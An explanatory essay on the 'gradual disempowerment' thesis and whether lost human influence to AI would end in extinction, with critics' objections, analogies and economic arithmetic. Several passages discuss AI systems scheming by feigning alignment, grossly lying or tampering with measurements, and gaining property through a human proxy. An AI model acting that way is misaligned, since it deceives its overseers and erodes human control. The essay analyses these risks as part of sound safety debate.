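# Does gradual disempowerment end in catastrophe? The dispute over the final step from lost human influence to extinction or ruin

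## What is gradual disempowerment, and what would make it an existential catastrophe?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without a coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea in January 2025 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

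Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a process in which people lose control of the institutions they live under through many separate decisions to use AI in place of humans. AI improves in small steps, and employers, officials and audiences increasingly find it cheaper or better than the human alternative. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk imagined an abrupt takeover, in which one or more AI systems outmanoeuvre the people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think the gradual process could also amount to an existential catastrophe, which means, roughly, human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Some critics find the loss of influence plausible but doubt that it would lead to extinction or permanent ruin.

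### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, each of which leans on the ones before it.

1. Economies, cultures and states at present give people, on the whole, much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep it so. People control these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
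3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If the failures build up together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and a permanent loss of that kind would be an existential catastrophe.

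To see the economic part, suppose an accountancy firm keeps its human staff while a rival replaces its own with AI and halves its fees. The firm can do the same or lose its clients, and its accountants lose their wages either way. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure at every level of decision-making, with those who resist it eventually giving way to competitors who do not. The harm may also extend beyond wages. If a business already makes money from products its customers regret using, better AI will increase both its profits and their regret, which is an example of the fourth claim.

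In culture, AI replaces people as makers of songs, stories and news, and even as companions. Until now, a song or belief could spread only if people cared to pass it on, and a custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This crude filter kept culture tied to human beings. Once AI systems write, recommend and repeat much of what circulates, material can spread without passing through that filter, including material that exploits people's weaknesses.

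*Gradual Disempowerment* uses tax as its example for the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to do so, or to make sure they have a voice.

### Implicit alignment

The tax example shows what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, the tendency of economies, cultures and states to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. ("Alignment" in this field means a match between what a system does and what people want from it.) Nobody has to intend this, because even a ruler who cares nothing for the population needs farmers, clerks and soldiers, who can work badly, leave or refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to a related problem from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, says governments have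 the same incentives because happier and healthier people are more productive, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. It adds that anyone who attempts something big today needs a large workforce and has to persuade those workers that the project is good or at least tolerable, which is unnecessary if the workers are AI systems.

Replacing human work would also weaken deliberate control. Consumer choice depends on money, and most people's money comes from wages. A vote binds a government only as long as officials, police and soldiers act on the result, and their work could be replaced too. The two kinds of influence in the second claim are therefore less independent than they look, and a society could keep its elections and shops while people's votes and purchases lost much of their influence.

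Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people could use one kind of influence to recover another. The links between systems could make this harder. Suppose voters try to protect jobs by law. The companies that gain from automation have growing sums to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they automate further and have more to spend next time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the good record of past technology is little reassurance, because earlier machines never removed the need for human participation altogether. This argument is based on incentives and has no direct historical test. No society has yet run without its people's labour, so nobody has observed what happens to implicit alignment when that labour is no longer needed.

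Even if the argument is right, people could lose influence in two very different ways, which Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

A hypothetical example shows how far the relative and absolute conditions can differ. Suppose people receive 60% of all income, and then their income doubles while the whole economy grows twentyfold. They are now twice as rich, but their share has fallen to 6%. They may have lost nearly all their economic weight without anyone going hungry. Much of the dispute over the final step is about whether, and how, the relative condition would lead to the absolute one.

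### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome can therefore qualify even if it leaves survivors.

The word "permanently" still sets a high bar. Bostrom would count even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable disaster, extremely horrible but one from which humanity could eventually recover. The definition doesn't specify speed, however, and the concept included slow catastrophes from the start, more than twenty years before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment. One of his four classes of existential risk is "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation moves gradually and irrevocably towards losing nearly everything we value. In one of his examples,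 evolutionary competition erodes humanity's core values, and he warned that such a process might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. He sorts the possible catastrophes by what remains afterwards: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form with no way out. He calls the third an unrecoverable dystopia and describes it as a world with "little or no value". Gradual disempowerment that permanently ended human control would fit this description only if the resulting world were also very bad, and whether it would be is a separate argument.

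The two definitions also differ in whose potential is at stake. Bostrom's refers to intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include machines, while Ord's refers to humanity. If AI systems replaced people and built something of great value, that might not be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, allows that from an impartial point of view such a replacement need not be catastrophic, provided the successors have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans matter. Ord's definition better fits the argument over gradual disempowerment, which is mostly about what happens to people.

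Greaves also explains why analysts define existential catastrophe to include more than extinction. She gives examples that seem about as bad but leave people alive, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild beyond subsistence, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or a climate so altered that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people. But she points out that people living just after a totalitarian takeover cannot be certain it will last, so they cannot be certain that the loss is permanent. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to judge, since no takeover would mark the start of the loss. People might argue for decades over whether it had become permanent.

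### Neighbouring ideas

Three other terms recur in this debate, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Intent alignment is a property of a single AI system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the usual definition in 2018 in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, under which an AI is aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives rather than competence, so an aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction or make a bad mistake. When one system serves one person or group, researchers also call this single-single alignment. In the accountancy example, every AI might be perfectly aligned in this sense, doing the books as its client wishes, and the accountants would still be out of work. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to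 prevent gradual disempowerment.

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own seize power from people. Gradual disempowerment requires neither such goals nor a seizure of power, although a society that had handed most of its work to AI might be easier to take over.

In power concentration, a small group of people uses AI to gain control over everyone else, so humans are still in charge. 80,000 Hours treats this as a distinct problem from takeover by misaligned AI, while noting that some of the same dynamics could produce either. Power concentration also overlaps with gradual disempowerment, since both can involve a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes. The two differ in who ends up with the influence that most people lose, which affects whether anyone with power would still want humanity to survive.

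### The chain and its last link

With these terms in place, the argument reduces to a chain of four links:

AI replaces people → people lose influence → the loss becomes permanent → extinction or ruin follows.

The chain holds only if every link does. A reader could be sure of the first three and still think catastrophe unlikely.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that each step in a chain like this needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. Their own chain for disempowerment begins with the transfer of important decisions to AI, continues as human agency erodes and people lose any realistic means of restoring it, and ends in permanent disempowerment. They treat extinction as a separate endpoint with a heavier burden of proof. Because human populations are spread across the globe and live in very different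 circumstances, an argument for extinction has to show why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail. Permanent disempowerment, as they define it, is compatible with survival and even material prosperity.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which models AI dangers as sequences of hazard, event and consequence, gives two other accounts of the final step. It defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of lesser disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Its flowchart of gradual disempowerment has no critical event. Instead, AI pushes people out of paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The flowchart ends there, without showing whether anyone would feed them. Because one ending is a sudden shock to a weakened society and the other is a slow loss of livelihood,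 evidence for one would do little to support the other.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual scenarios, disputes the earlier steps rather than the final one. He objects that the feedback loops in these scenarios only reinforce the risk, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it, possibly well before the most advanced systems arrive. If he is right, the process may stall, reverse or break into open conflict, and the question of how it ends in extinction may never arise in the form that Kulveit and colleagues give it.

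A critic of the final step can accept that AI will do nearly all the work, that strikes, votes and purchases will stop mattering, and that nobody will be able to reverse the change, and still ask why people would die. Many people today survive with almost no influence over the institutions that govern them.

Proponents can answer in two ways. They can say that permanent loss of control already destroys humanity's potential, which makes the final step true by definition. The abstract of the 2025 paper reads this way. Or they can name a process that would take powerless people from relative comfort to death or permanent misery. The paper's companion summary for general readers hints at one when it warns of "human extinction or similar outcomes" on the ground that human flourishing takes a lot of resources. The first answer depends on what makes a future valuable, which no forecast will settle.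 The second is a prediction, so a critic can fairly ask how it would come about.

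## What does the 2025 account say about the final step, and what do critics find missing?

Kulveit and colleagues predict extinction in one sentence, at the end of their summary for general readers. Their reasons are that the disempowerment would be "global and permanent" and that human flourishing takes a lot of resources.

The first reason rules out rescue. If only one country lost control of its institutions, others could take in its people, and if the loss were temporary, people could rebuild. The second reason concerns what people would go without, but it leaves a gap because flourishing takes far more resources than survival. A family in a rich country could lose most of its income and be miserable without starving. For this to end in extinction, something has to take almost everything people have, including the small part that keeps them alive, and nobody can be willing to give that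 part back. The sentence doesn't identify such a process, and it gives no threshold at which people would start to die, no date and no probability. The July 2025 version contains the identical sentence.

In the abstract, Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a loss of influence "precipitating an existential catastrophe through the permanent disempowerment of humanity". "Precipitating" implies that the disempowerment brings on a later event, but the sentence doesn't mention one. In the introduction to the January version, they used a more exact verb, describing an irrecoverable loss of potential as "constituting" an existential catastrophe. In the sixth claim of their argument, they also treat the loss itself as the catastrophe. The formal argument therefore doesn't depend on extinction, which is an additional prediction.

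The economy, culture and the state also lead to different endings.

| System | What people lose | How they lose it | Would this kill them? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages, and the power to buy what they need | AI takes over paid work | Yes, if nothing replaces the wages | How far incomes would fall, and why nobody would make up the difference |
| Culture | Influence over art, beliefs and companionship, and some of their ability to organise | AI produces and spreads more of what circulates | Not directly | Which cultural change would be deadly |
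| State | Representation and autonomy | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on people's work | Not directly | Why neglect would turn into starvation or killing |

Of the outcomes the paper describes, only the economic one comes close to death. In that scenario, household buying power falls unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. The account of the state ends in lost autonomy, and citizens can live indefinitely under a government that has stopped listening to them. The paper also compares disempowered people to farm cattle, which have no say in how the farm runs but are fed because the farmer wants their milk and meat. The comparison fits people who are still useful to someone, but people nobody needs would have to be fed for some other reason.

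Together, the three losses might cause an outcome that none of them would cause alone. People lose their wages, the state has little reason to replace that income, and a culture that AI has reshaped makes it harder for people to organise and demand help. This is a fair reading of the claim that failures in one system worsen failures in the others. People are then left with no income and no leverage, and their survival depends on whether anyone feeds them anyway.

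Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who publishes as thezvi, is blunter than the paper about the ending. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a favourable review of the paper, he writes that humans are unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. He argues that people who hand more decisions to AI will beat those who hand over fewer, while the AI systems compete with one another for goals such as making the most money. People lose control, then a growing part of real resources, "and then soon there are no longer any humans around". Mowshowitz also says that today's institutions often do a terrible job and that people get by because there is so much surplus to waste. His prediction therefore holds only if competition uses up that surplus, which AI would presumably make much larger.

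### Roger's request for a story

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised the objection in the public discussion after the paper's release. He accepts that implicit alignment is probably real, and that people would need clever solutions, a lot of money and political will to replace it. But he has trouble seeing how everyone could lose power without a few people, or misaligned AI systems, first gaining enormous power.

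He lists three things that he expects to stay true.

The first is baseline alignment. He expects AI systems to follow their creators' intentions closely enough that the creators can, if they want to, easily prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements. This must also hold for later systems that the AIs help build. Roger isn't very confident. He gives roughly a 20% chance that AIs able to replace humans will scheme, which means pretending to be aligned while working towards goals of their own. He also gives roughly a 10% chance that AIs will lie and tamper grossly even without scheming, despite some effort to stop them. If the 10% applies only to cases without scheming, the chance that baseline alignment fails is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10, or about 28%. He expects some lying in any case, much as some companies lie today, and thinks an AI "police" could keep it rare.

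Roger also thinks no powerful society will give highly productive AIs human-like rights, above all the right to own property, until it is fairly confident that they share human values. A firm run entirely by AI might have the legal status of a company, but people would still own its profits.

His last assumption is that there will be no hot global war, meaning a conflict that people think worth fighting even though it has a decent chance of destroying humanity, or of lasting forever and consuming all resources. He gives no number for this or for AI rights, and he admits that ruling out such a war may assume the conclusion. But he thinks a war would more likely start for other reasons, such as one state's fear of falling behind another. It would then be a disaster with or without gradual disempowerment.

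If all this holds, the owners of AI companies are still human and know what their AIs are doing. Politicians can see that a policy is ruinous and change it, and audiences can choose what to watch. Roger then asks about what seems to be missing. How did the shareholders lose their money? If everyone is starving while the state builds gold statues for AI gods, why does no politician win an election by promising to stop? If AI-made media have already persuaded a tenth of the population to prefer the statues to food, why don't the rest notice and protect themselves?

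He would like a simple scenario, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and AIs end up spreading through space with values that no human endorses while the remaining people slowly starve. The scenario must not end with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge. He calls this missing scenario an "existence proof", a mathematical term for showing that at least one example of something exists. An earlier essay about out-of-control AI had persuaded him by telling one concrete story.

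The story only has to be plausible, which is a much lower bar than being likely. The request is still hard to meet because the story has to rule out every ending in which some human stays in charge, and Roger thinks the paper's own dynamics tend to produce those endings.

He is not optimistic about AI either. He thinks his three assumptions are only somewhat likely to hold, and that if any of them failed, especially baseline alignment, the feedback loops the paper describes would make the failure hard to undo. But he expects such a failure to be catastrophic in many other scenarios too, so he would rather work on keeping the assumptions true than on gradual disempowerment as a separate problem.

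### Douglas's reply

Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, answered Roger point by point, with a warning that his co-authors might not endorse all of it.

He agrees that people will probably be able to prevent gross lying, but he doesn't think much depends on it. Unethical companies and people who manipulate the public often do harm without outright lies, by selecting true facts to mislead or by ruthlessly optimising for something other than their customers' good. An AI police that punished only false statements would miss both.

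Douglas expects the legal limits on AI rights to hold, so AIs may own nothing on paper. But he also expects competition to push firms and governments to let AIs make more of the decisions, which people will struggle to check. He thinks Roger's assumption about rights will be the first of his assumptions to fail. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI could get around the law altogether by working through a person who lends it a bank account and a legal identity.

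Douglas agrees with Roger about war, though he adds that the mere prospect of one might create bad incentives.

Douglas is less willing to rely on owners and politicians. He says he has very little sense of what the companies he owns shares in are doing, and he suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their own companies. A chief executive who sees the harm can shut down a department, but can't easily end a harmful practice that every competitor also uses, because the first firm to stop loses business to the rest. Some politicians already leave their citizens in terrible material conditions because their own incentives favor other goals. An obviously bad outcome could therefore continue.

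These replies work well against the claim that people would stay in control, but they do much less to show that people would die. Douglas concludes that he can picture "pretty serious disempowerment" even without a takeover, in a world where none of Roger's assumptions has fully broken down. Roger could grant this and still ask why people would starve. The example of bad governments comes closest to an answer, because people do die of misgovernment. But most people under bad governments survive, and extinction would require a far more severe failure of this kind in every country.

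Roger replied that companies mostly serve their shareholders, which is why people buy shares in firms they know little about. If AI-run companies kept serving their shareholders, those shareholders would be rich enough to fund whatever they wanted. Something else would have to go wrong for them to lose too, and Roger still could not tell what.

Douglas also conceded that the paper does little to spell out how gradual disempowerment relates to AI takeover, and said that a decent part of his own interest comes from thinking it makes a takeover more likely. He compared it to a race between AI developers, which raises the risk in a similar way. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a risk factor for another catastrophe and need not be one itself. This would explain the final step, because AI systems with goals of their own would face people who had already given away most of their means of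 resistance. But it gives up what was new in the 2025 paper, the argument that a catastrophe could happen without a takeover.

One participant in the same discussion put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy at around 40%, against about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AIs after countermeasures. Even this pessimistic estimate does not clearly support the final step. The 40% includes futures in which a dictator or a few shareholders do extremely well, so it gives little indication of how likely it is that everyone dies.

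### Greenblatt's charge

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks the paper hasn't adequately supported its conclusion. He assumes for the sake of argument that developers can align each AI with its user at little extra cost, and asks how all humans could then lose power. He argues that shareholders, board members and officials would vote and bargain to keep their positions, and could ask an AI whether a proposed arrangement would make them lose control. His argument doesn't require them to be wise or to cooperate. They may waste a great deal by fighting one another, but some of them would normally still end up in charge.

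Greenblatt admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because a contest can in principle ruin everyone in it. For example, a hundred fishing companies could each gain by taking a bigger catch, but together empty the sea and all go bankrupt. He accepts that a struggle for power could work the same way, with each side's efforts harming the others until people have almost nothing and something non-human has the rest. But he sees no very plausible case for this, and says the paper doesn't provide one. A proponent would have to show that the struggle consumes a large part of everything humans own, and explain how humans lose the rest.

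Greenblatt finds it pretty plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during a period of very rapid AI progress, even if alignment were not a concern. He also finds it at least somewhat plausible that a failure to cooperate could lead to human power grabs, the spread of biological weapons, or industrial growth so extreme that it boils the oceans. But he says that the paper does not describe these threats and that most of its proposed remedies would not help with them. He also thinks most such threats would not leave all humans without power, with the exception of power-seeking by misaligned AI. His disagreement is therefore about what would cause a disaster, and he would not accept evidence of other dangers as support for the route the paper describes.

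A defender of the paper answered Greenblatt with a simple model. Two groups of people, A and B, each have an AI, and whichever group has more power at the end of the week survives. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by then. Group B asks for the same thing, but only in ways that ensure its humans stay in charge. This condition limits what B's AI can do, so the defender expects A to win, with A's humans no longer in power.

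The model shows how a cautious group could lose a race, but it doesn't explain the final step because it assumes that the weaker group does not survive. Greenblatt asked why both groups could not survive. He would rather know how much power B, the group that keeps its humans in charge, loses relative to A, and whether it loses some every week or only once. If B loses power only once, it ends up a little weaker than A and then holds its position.

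In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects to an earlier part of the argument, where he says the 2025 paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He argues that aligned AI might make better decisions than selfish and closed-minded people, and might even increase people's effective control over their situation. If so, losing direct involvement is not in itself harmful, and proponents have to explain when it becomes harmful. Davidson thinks catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than catastrophe from extreme power concentration or misaligned AI.

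### The monkeys and the forest

One of the paper's co-authors has come close to telling the kind of story Roger wanted, in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Responding to the suggestion that people would be safe if each of them had a loyal AI representative, he said that even fully aligned representatives might fail to solve important collective problems in people's favour. He was not certain, and thought it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

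In his example, several neighbouring states are in an arms race, and each has an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they can't take back. A state with a less capable diplomat might also reject a complicated agreement because it feared losing its power under the terms later.

The longer story is about monkeys, who stand for people, and humans, who stand for AI. The monkeys live in a large and valuable forest beside a city where humans do all the important business. Some monkeys have human representatives who argue sincerely for their interests, and some own index funds. Other humans, companies and governments don't care about monkeys and concentrate on their own growth and security. The representatives can't always make as much money as these independent humans, so they become a small group with little power.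 The government and private companies regularly bid for the forest or tax it heavily. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

The story includes much of what the critics assume, since the representatives are loyal and some of the monkeys start with money. Its first weak point is the independent humans, who in the AI version would be AI systems or AI-run organisations getting rich for themselves. If people owned them, those people would receive the profits and the story would end with wealthy shareholders. The AIs therefore need either the property rights that Roger thinks societies will withhold or the practical control that Douglas expects them to gain anyway.

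The next step depends on how much less the representatives earn and for how long. Suppose monkeys begin with 90% of all wealth and earn 8% a year, while the independent humans earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. After a century the monkeys have about 59% of the total, and after two centuries about 19%. If the representatives instead faced a single cost at the start and then earned 10% like everyone else, the monkeys' share would fall once and then hold steady. Greenblatt identified this difference between a continuing and a one-time cost of alignment as a likely source of his disagreement with the paper's defenders.

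Even with the continuing cost, the monkeys' wealth in this example grows about 2,200-fold in the first century while they lose influence. In the story, this relative loss becomes an absolute one only because of the forest, since nobody can make more land and the richest bidders set its price.

But a high price also benefits whoever sells, so it isn't obvious why the monkeys go broke. Whether they do depends on how much they earn by investing the proceeds. Suppose that a piece of forest would rent for 4 units of money in the first year and that the rent rises by 6% a year. A buyer who expects a 10% return would pay 4 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06), or 100 units. A monkey sells at that price, invests the 100 and rents the land back. It can pay the rent forever if its investments also earn 10%, but if they earn only 8%, the money runs out after about 37 years.

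So the ending can follow from the earlier steps if the representatives keep earning less each year. A heavy tax on the sale could have the same effect. Something must also force the sale, because a monkey that owned its land and owed no tax on it could refuse every offer. The story therefore depends on a government that taxes or takes the forest without exempting the creatures that live there, which is more believable once the monkeys have no political weight.

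The story ends with the monkeys running out of money. They would die only if every representative, owner, charity and government also declined to support them. The cost of that support relative to the wealth of the whole economy is therefore important, but the story doesn't include it. Real humans have cleared forests full of monkeys and have also set aside reserves for them, so the comparison could support either ending. Another participant in the discussion hoped that people might become like housecats, well looked after by creatures they don't understand, but feared that they would go extinct like the dodo instead.

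The story meets part of Roger's request, because a critic can test its steps one at a time and no dictator takes over at the end. The co-author called it the closest simple analogy he had found, acknowledged that it has many moving parts, and invited others to say where it fails to match reality. Its two most doubtful steps are that rich AI systems appear that no person owns, and that everyone with money refuses to keep people alive.

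### When a forecast can leave its ending open

A proponent might reply that Roger and Greenblatt ask for too much detail, because people often predict a loss without knowing what form it will take. A spectator can be almost certain that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, without being able to predict any of the moves. But that prediction depends on the grandmaster trying to win. Gradual disempowerment involves no coordinated opponent, so this reasoning works better for AI takeover, where something is trying to beat us.

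Insurers can also estimate how many of their customers will die next year without knowing what will kill them. They can do this because they have records of millions of earlier lives, but nobody has comparable records of societies that stopped needing their people.

A better comparison for gradual disempowerment is a town whose only well has dried up. Anyone can predict that life there will change drastically, but the townspeople might survive by leaving, digging a new well or bringing in water by lorry. Someone who predicts their deaths has to explain why all of these would fail. Likewise, a proponent doesn't need to know which industry will automate first to argue that people will lose the income and influence they now depend on. To predict extinction, the proponent must also explain why gifts, public support, private savings and small-scale farming would not keep anyone alive.

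Detailed stories have a drawback too, since each added step makes a story less likely. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33% chance. Roger could find flaws in ten stories without showing that extinction is unlikely, because many unlikely routes might add up to a substantial risk. This defence is reasonable if there are several plausible routes, but not if they all depend on the same unexplained step, such as everyone with resources refusing to feed those without.

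Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to keep the predictions apart. They use F for a hazardous process that involves AI, whether sudden or gradual, and define a separate probability of avoiding each bad ending if F occurs. For extinction they write this as

P(extinction | F) = 1 − Q_bio,

where Q_bio is the chance that humanity avoids biological extinction. They define Q_agency in the same way for avoiding a permanent loss of human influence. The two can be very different. To take invented numbers, if Q_agency were 30% and Q_bio were 98%, the process would have a 70% chance of ending human influence for good and a 2% chance of ending the species. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues say about votes, taxes, lobbying and culture is a reason to think that Q_agency is low. To show that Q_bio is low as well, they would need evidence about such things as food, shelter and violence.

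A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. They also hold that people's failure to regain influence by a certain date does not show that the loss is permanent. Someone who calls the loss of control an existential catastrophe in itself does not have to explain how people would die, but must still explain why they could never recover.

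Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into those that occur with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that occur without one. Permanent disempowerment could belong to the second group, which an analyst can leave out only by assuming that its probability is zero. So even if Roger and Greenblatt are right that the 2025 account gives no convincing route to mass death, humanity could still lose control permanently. Jedlička expects people to resist before that happens, and also criticises gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption.

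A forecast of extinction from gradual disempowerment has to explain why people would be unable to get food in an economy that may be richer than any before it, because lack of food is the cause of death in the resource-based version Kulveit and colleagues suggest. The forecast can reasonably be vague about dates, which country suffers first, and whether hunger or disease kills more people, since none of these affects whether the process is deadly.

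## Could people lose the means to live while the economy grows?

People can starve in a growing economy if the price of food rises faster than their incomes. In Bengal in 1943, wartime spending helped push up the price of rice while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind, and two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine, although some historians dispute the harvest figures. Labourers could starve without anyone wanting them dead, because other buyers could pay more for the rice.

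Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have a similar effect worldwide. In their scenario, AI takes over paid work, AI-run businesses use growing amounts of land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become too expensive for people while the economy produces more than ever. They also suggest that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because serving AI would be more profitable.

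The point about supply chains adds little to the argument about wages and prices. Even hundredfold growth in the computer industry would close a bakery only if it left customers with less to spend or raised the price of flour, rent or power, and that argument already covers both effects. The exceptions are goods that need a great many customers to be worth making, such as some medicines.

### The return of Malthus

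The economists Korinek and Stiglitz described this danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2018), seven years before the gradual disempowerment paper. They start from Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that a population tends to grow until it has barely enough to live on. Rich countries have escaped this for two centuries because production has grown faster than population. Korinek and Stiglitz ask what would happen if AI systems multiplied too, and competed with people for the same limited resources.

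People turn food and housing into more people, and AI systems could turn energy, silicon and aluminium into more AI. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI is getting better at producing whatever people produce and that each unit of computing power keeps getting cheaper to make, while human biology hardly changes. They conclude that people will lose out to AI in the long run unless somebody intervenes.

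At first, people would enjoy cheap goods and face little competition from AI for what they want, because much of what AI needs at that stage, such as silicon, is of little use to them. Later, there would be so much AI that its demand would raise the price of land and energy. People's incomes would not keep pace, and the human population would fall.

Korinek and Stiglitz don't think this requires anyone to starve. The population would also shrink if more and more people decided they couldn't afford enough space and education for the children they wanted. But even if each generation were half the size of the one before, it would take ten generations, or roughly 300 years, for eight billion people to become about eight million. Those who remained would also each inherit more property and, if they could keep it, might have larger families. Low fertility is therefore a better reason to expect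 a small human population than extinction.

Korinek and Stiglitz's model also depends on the assumption that people do not, or cannot, own the AI systems. They think people might keep control while AI is only somewhat more intelligent, for instance by threatening to switch off its computers. They compare people facing a far more intelligent AI to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. If people did own the AI systems, they could use the profits to bid for land and energy themselves. The Malthusian argument therefore begins after the step that Roger and Greenblatt find hardest to believe.

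### Falling wages

Most people would notice the change first in their pay. Textbook economics suggests that people would always have some work, because even if AI were far more capable, more would be produced if people did the tasks where AI's advantage is smallest. But their wages could still be very low. If an AI system can do an hour of a clerk's work for ten cents, no employer will pay a clerk much more than ten cents for that hour.

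A wage can also be so low that no employer would hire at it. Korinek and Stiglitz point to a problem economists have described in developing countries, where workers paid too little to feed themselves become too weak to do the job. People could therefore become unemployable while still able to do useful work, unless somebody else met their basic needs.

Rising wages would not show that people were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. Economists disagree about how far labour's share of income would fall. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht asks which assumptions would be needed for it to fall to zero, including assumptions about how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out.

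American workers already receive an unusually small share of output. In the second quarter of 2026, their pay and benefits came to 52.8% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), so most of the fall came before recent AI. On a broader Commerce Department measure that covers the whole economy, workers received 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues used another series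 when they described the American share as stable at around 60% for over a century.

None of this is a collapse, since real hourly pay and benefits fell by only 0.1% over the previous year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The share of income that workers have lost also still goes to people. Corporate profits have reached a record share of American income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and those profits belong, directly or through funds, to human shareholders. People's survival depends less on labour's share than on the share they receive from all sources, which is still close to 100%.

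### What people could afford

A short formula shows when growth would leave people unable to live. Let *s* be the share of all income that people receive, whether from wages, property or public support. Let *Y* be the economy's total output and *p* the price of necessities compared with other goods. If people spent everything they had on necessities, the amount they could buy would be

*sY* / *p*.

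Suppose that output grows by 30% a year, people's share falls by 20% a year, and necessities become 10% more expensive each year. These numbers are only illustrative. Each year, the amount people can buy changes by a factor of

1.30 × 0.80 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.945,

which is a loss of about 5.5%. After about 41 years they can buy a tenth of what they could at the start. If the price of necessities stays flat instead, the factor is 1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04, and people can buy 4% more each year even though their share of income is collapsing just as fast.

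| Growth in output | Fall in people's share | Rise in the price of necessities | Yearly change in what people can buy | What they can buy after 41 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | −5.5% | One tenth as much |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | +4.0% | Five times as much |
| 30% | 15% | 10% | +0.5% | 1.2 times as much |
| 5% | 3% | 3% | −1.1% | 0.6 times as much |

People gain whenever output multiplied by their share grows faster than the price of necessities. In the first row, they would break even if prices rose by 4% a year. The third row shows that they would come out slightly ahead if their share fell by 15% a year instead of 20%. Because such small differences reverse the result, even a persuasive general argument about incentives can't establish whether people would end up richer or starving. The last row shows that people can also lose when growth is slow.

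The price of land and the human share of income are also linked, because landowners receive more rent when land becomes scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz explain that if other inputs can't easily replace land, landowners receive a rising share of income as the economy grows. People and their governments own nearly all the land today, so a steep rise in its price would increase the human share, or at least slow its fall, for as long as they kept the land. The first row of the table can come true only if people have sold or lost their land, though those who never owned any would be in trouble much sooner.

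Automation could also make food cheaper. Suppose a loaf of bread costs $1, of which 20 cents pays for land and energy and 80 cents for everything else. If automation cuts the 80 cents to 8, the loaf will cost more than $1 only if land and energy become more than 4.6 times as expensive. If they become twenty times as expensive, it will cost about $4.

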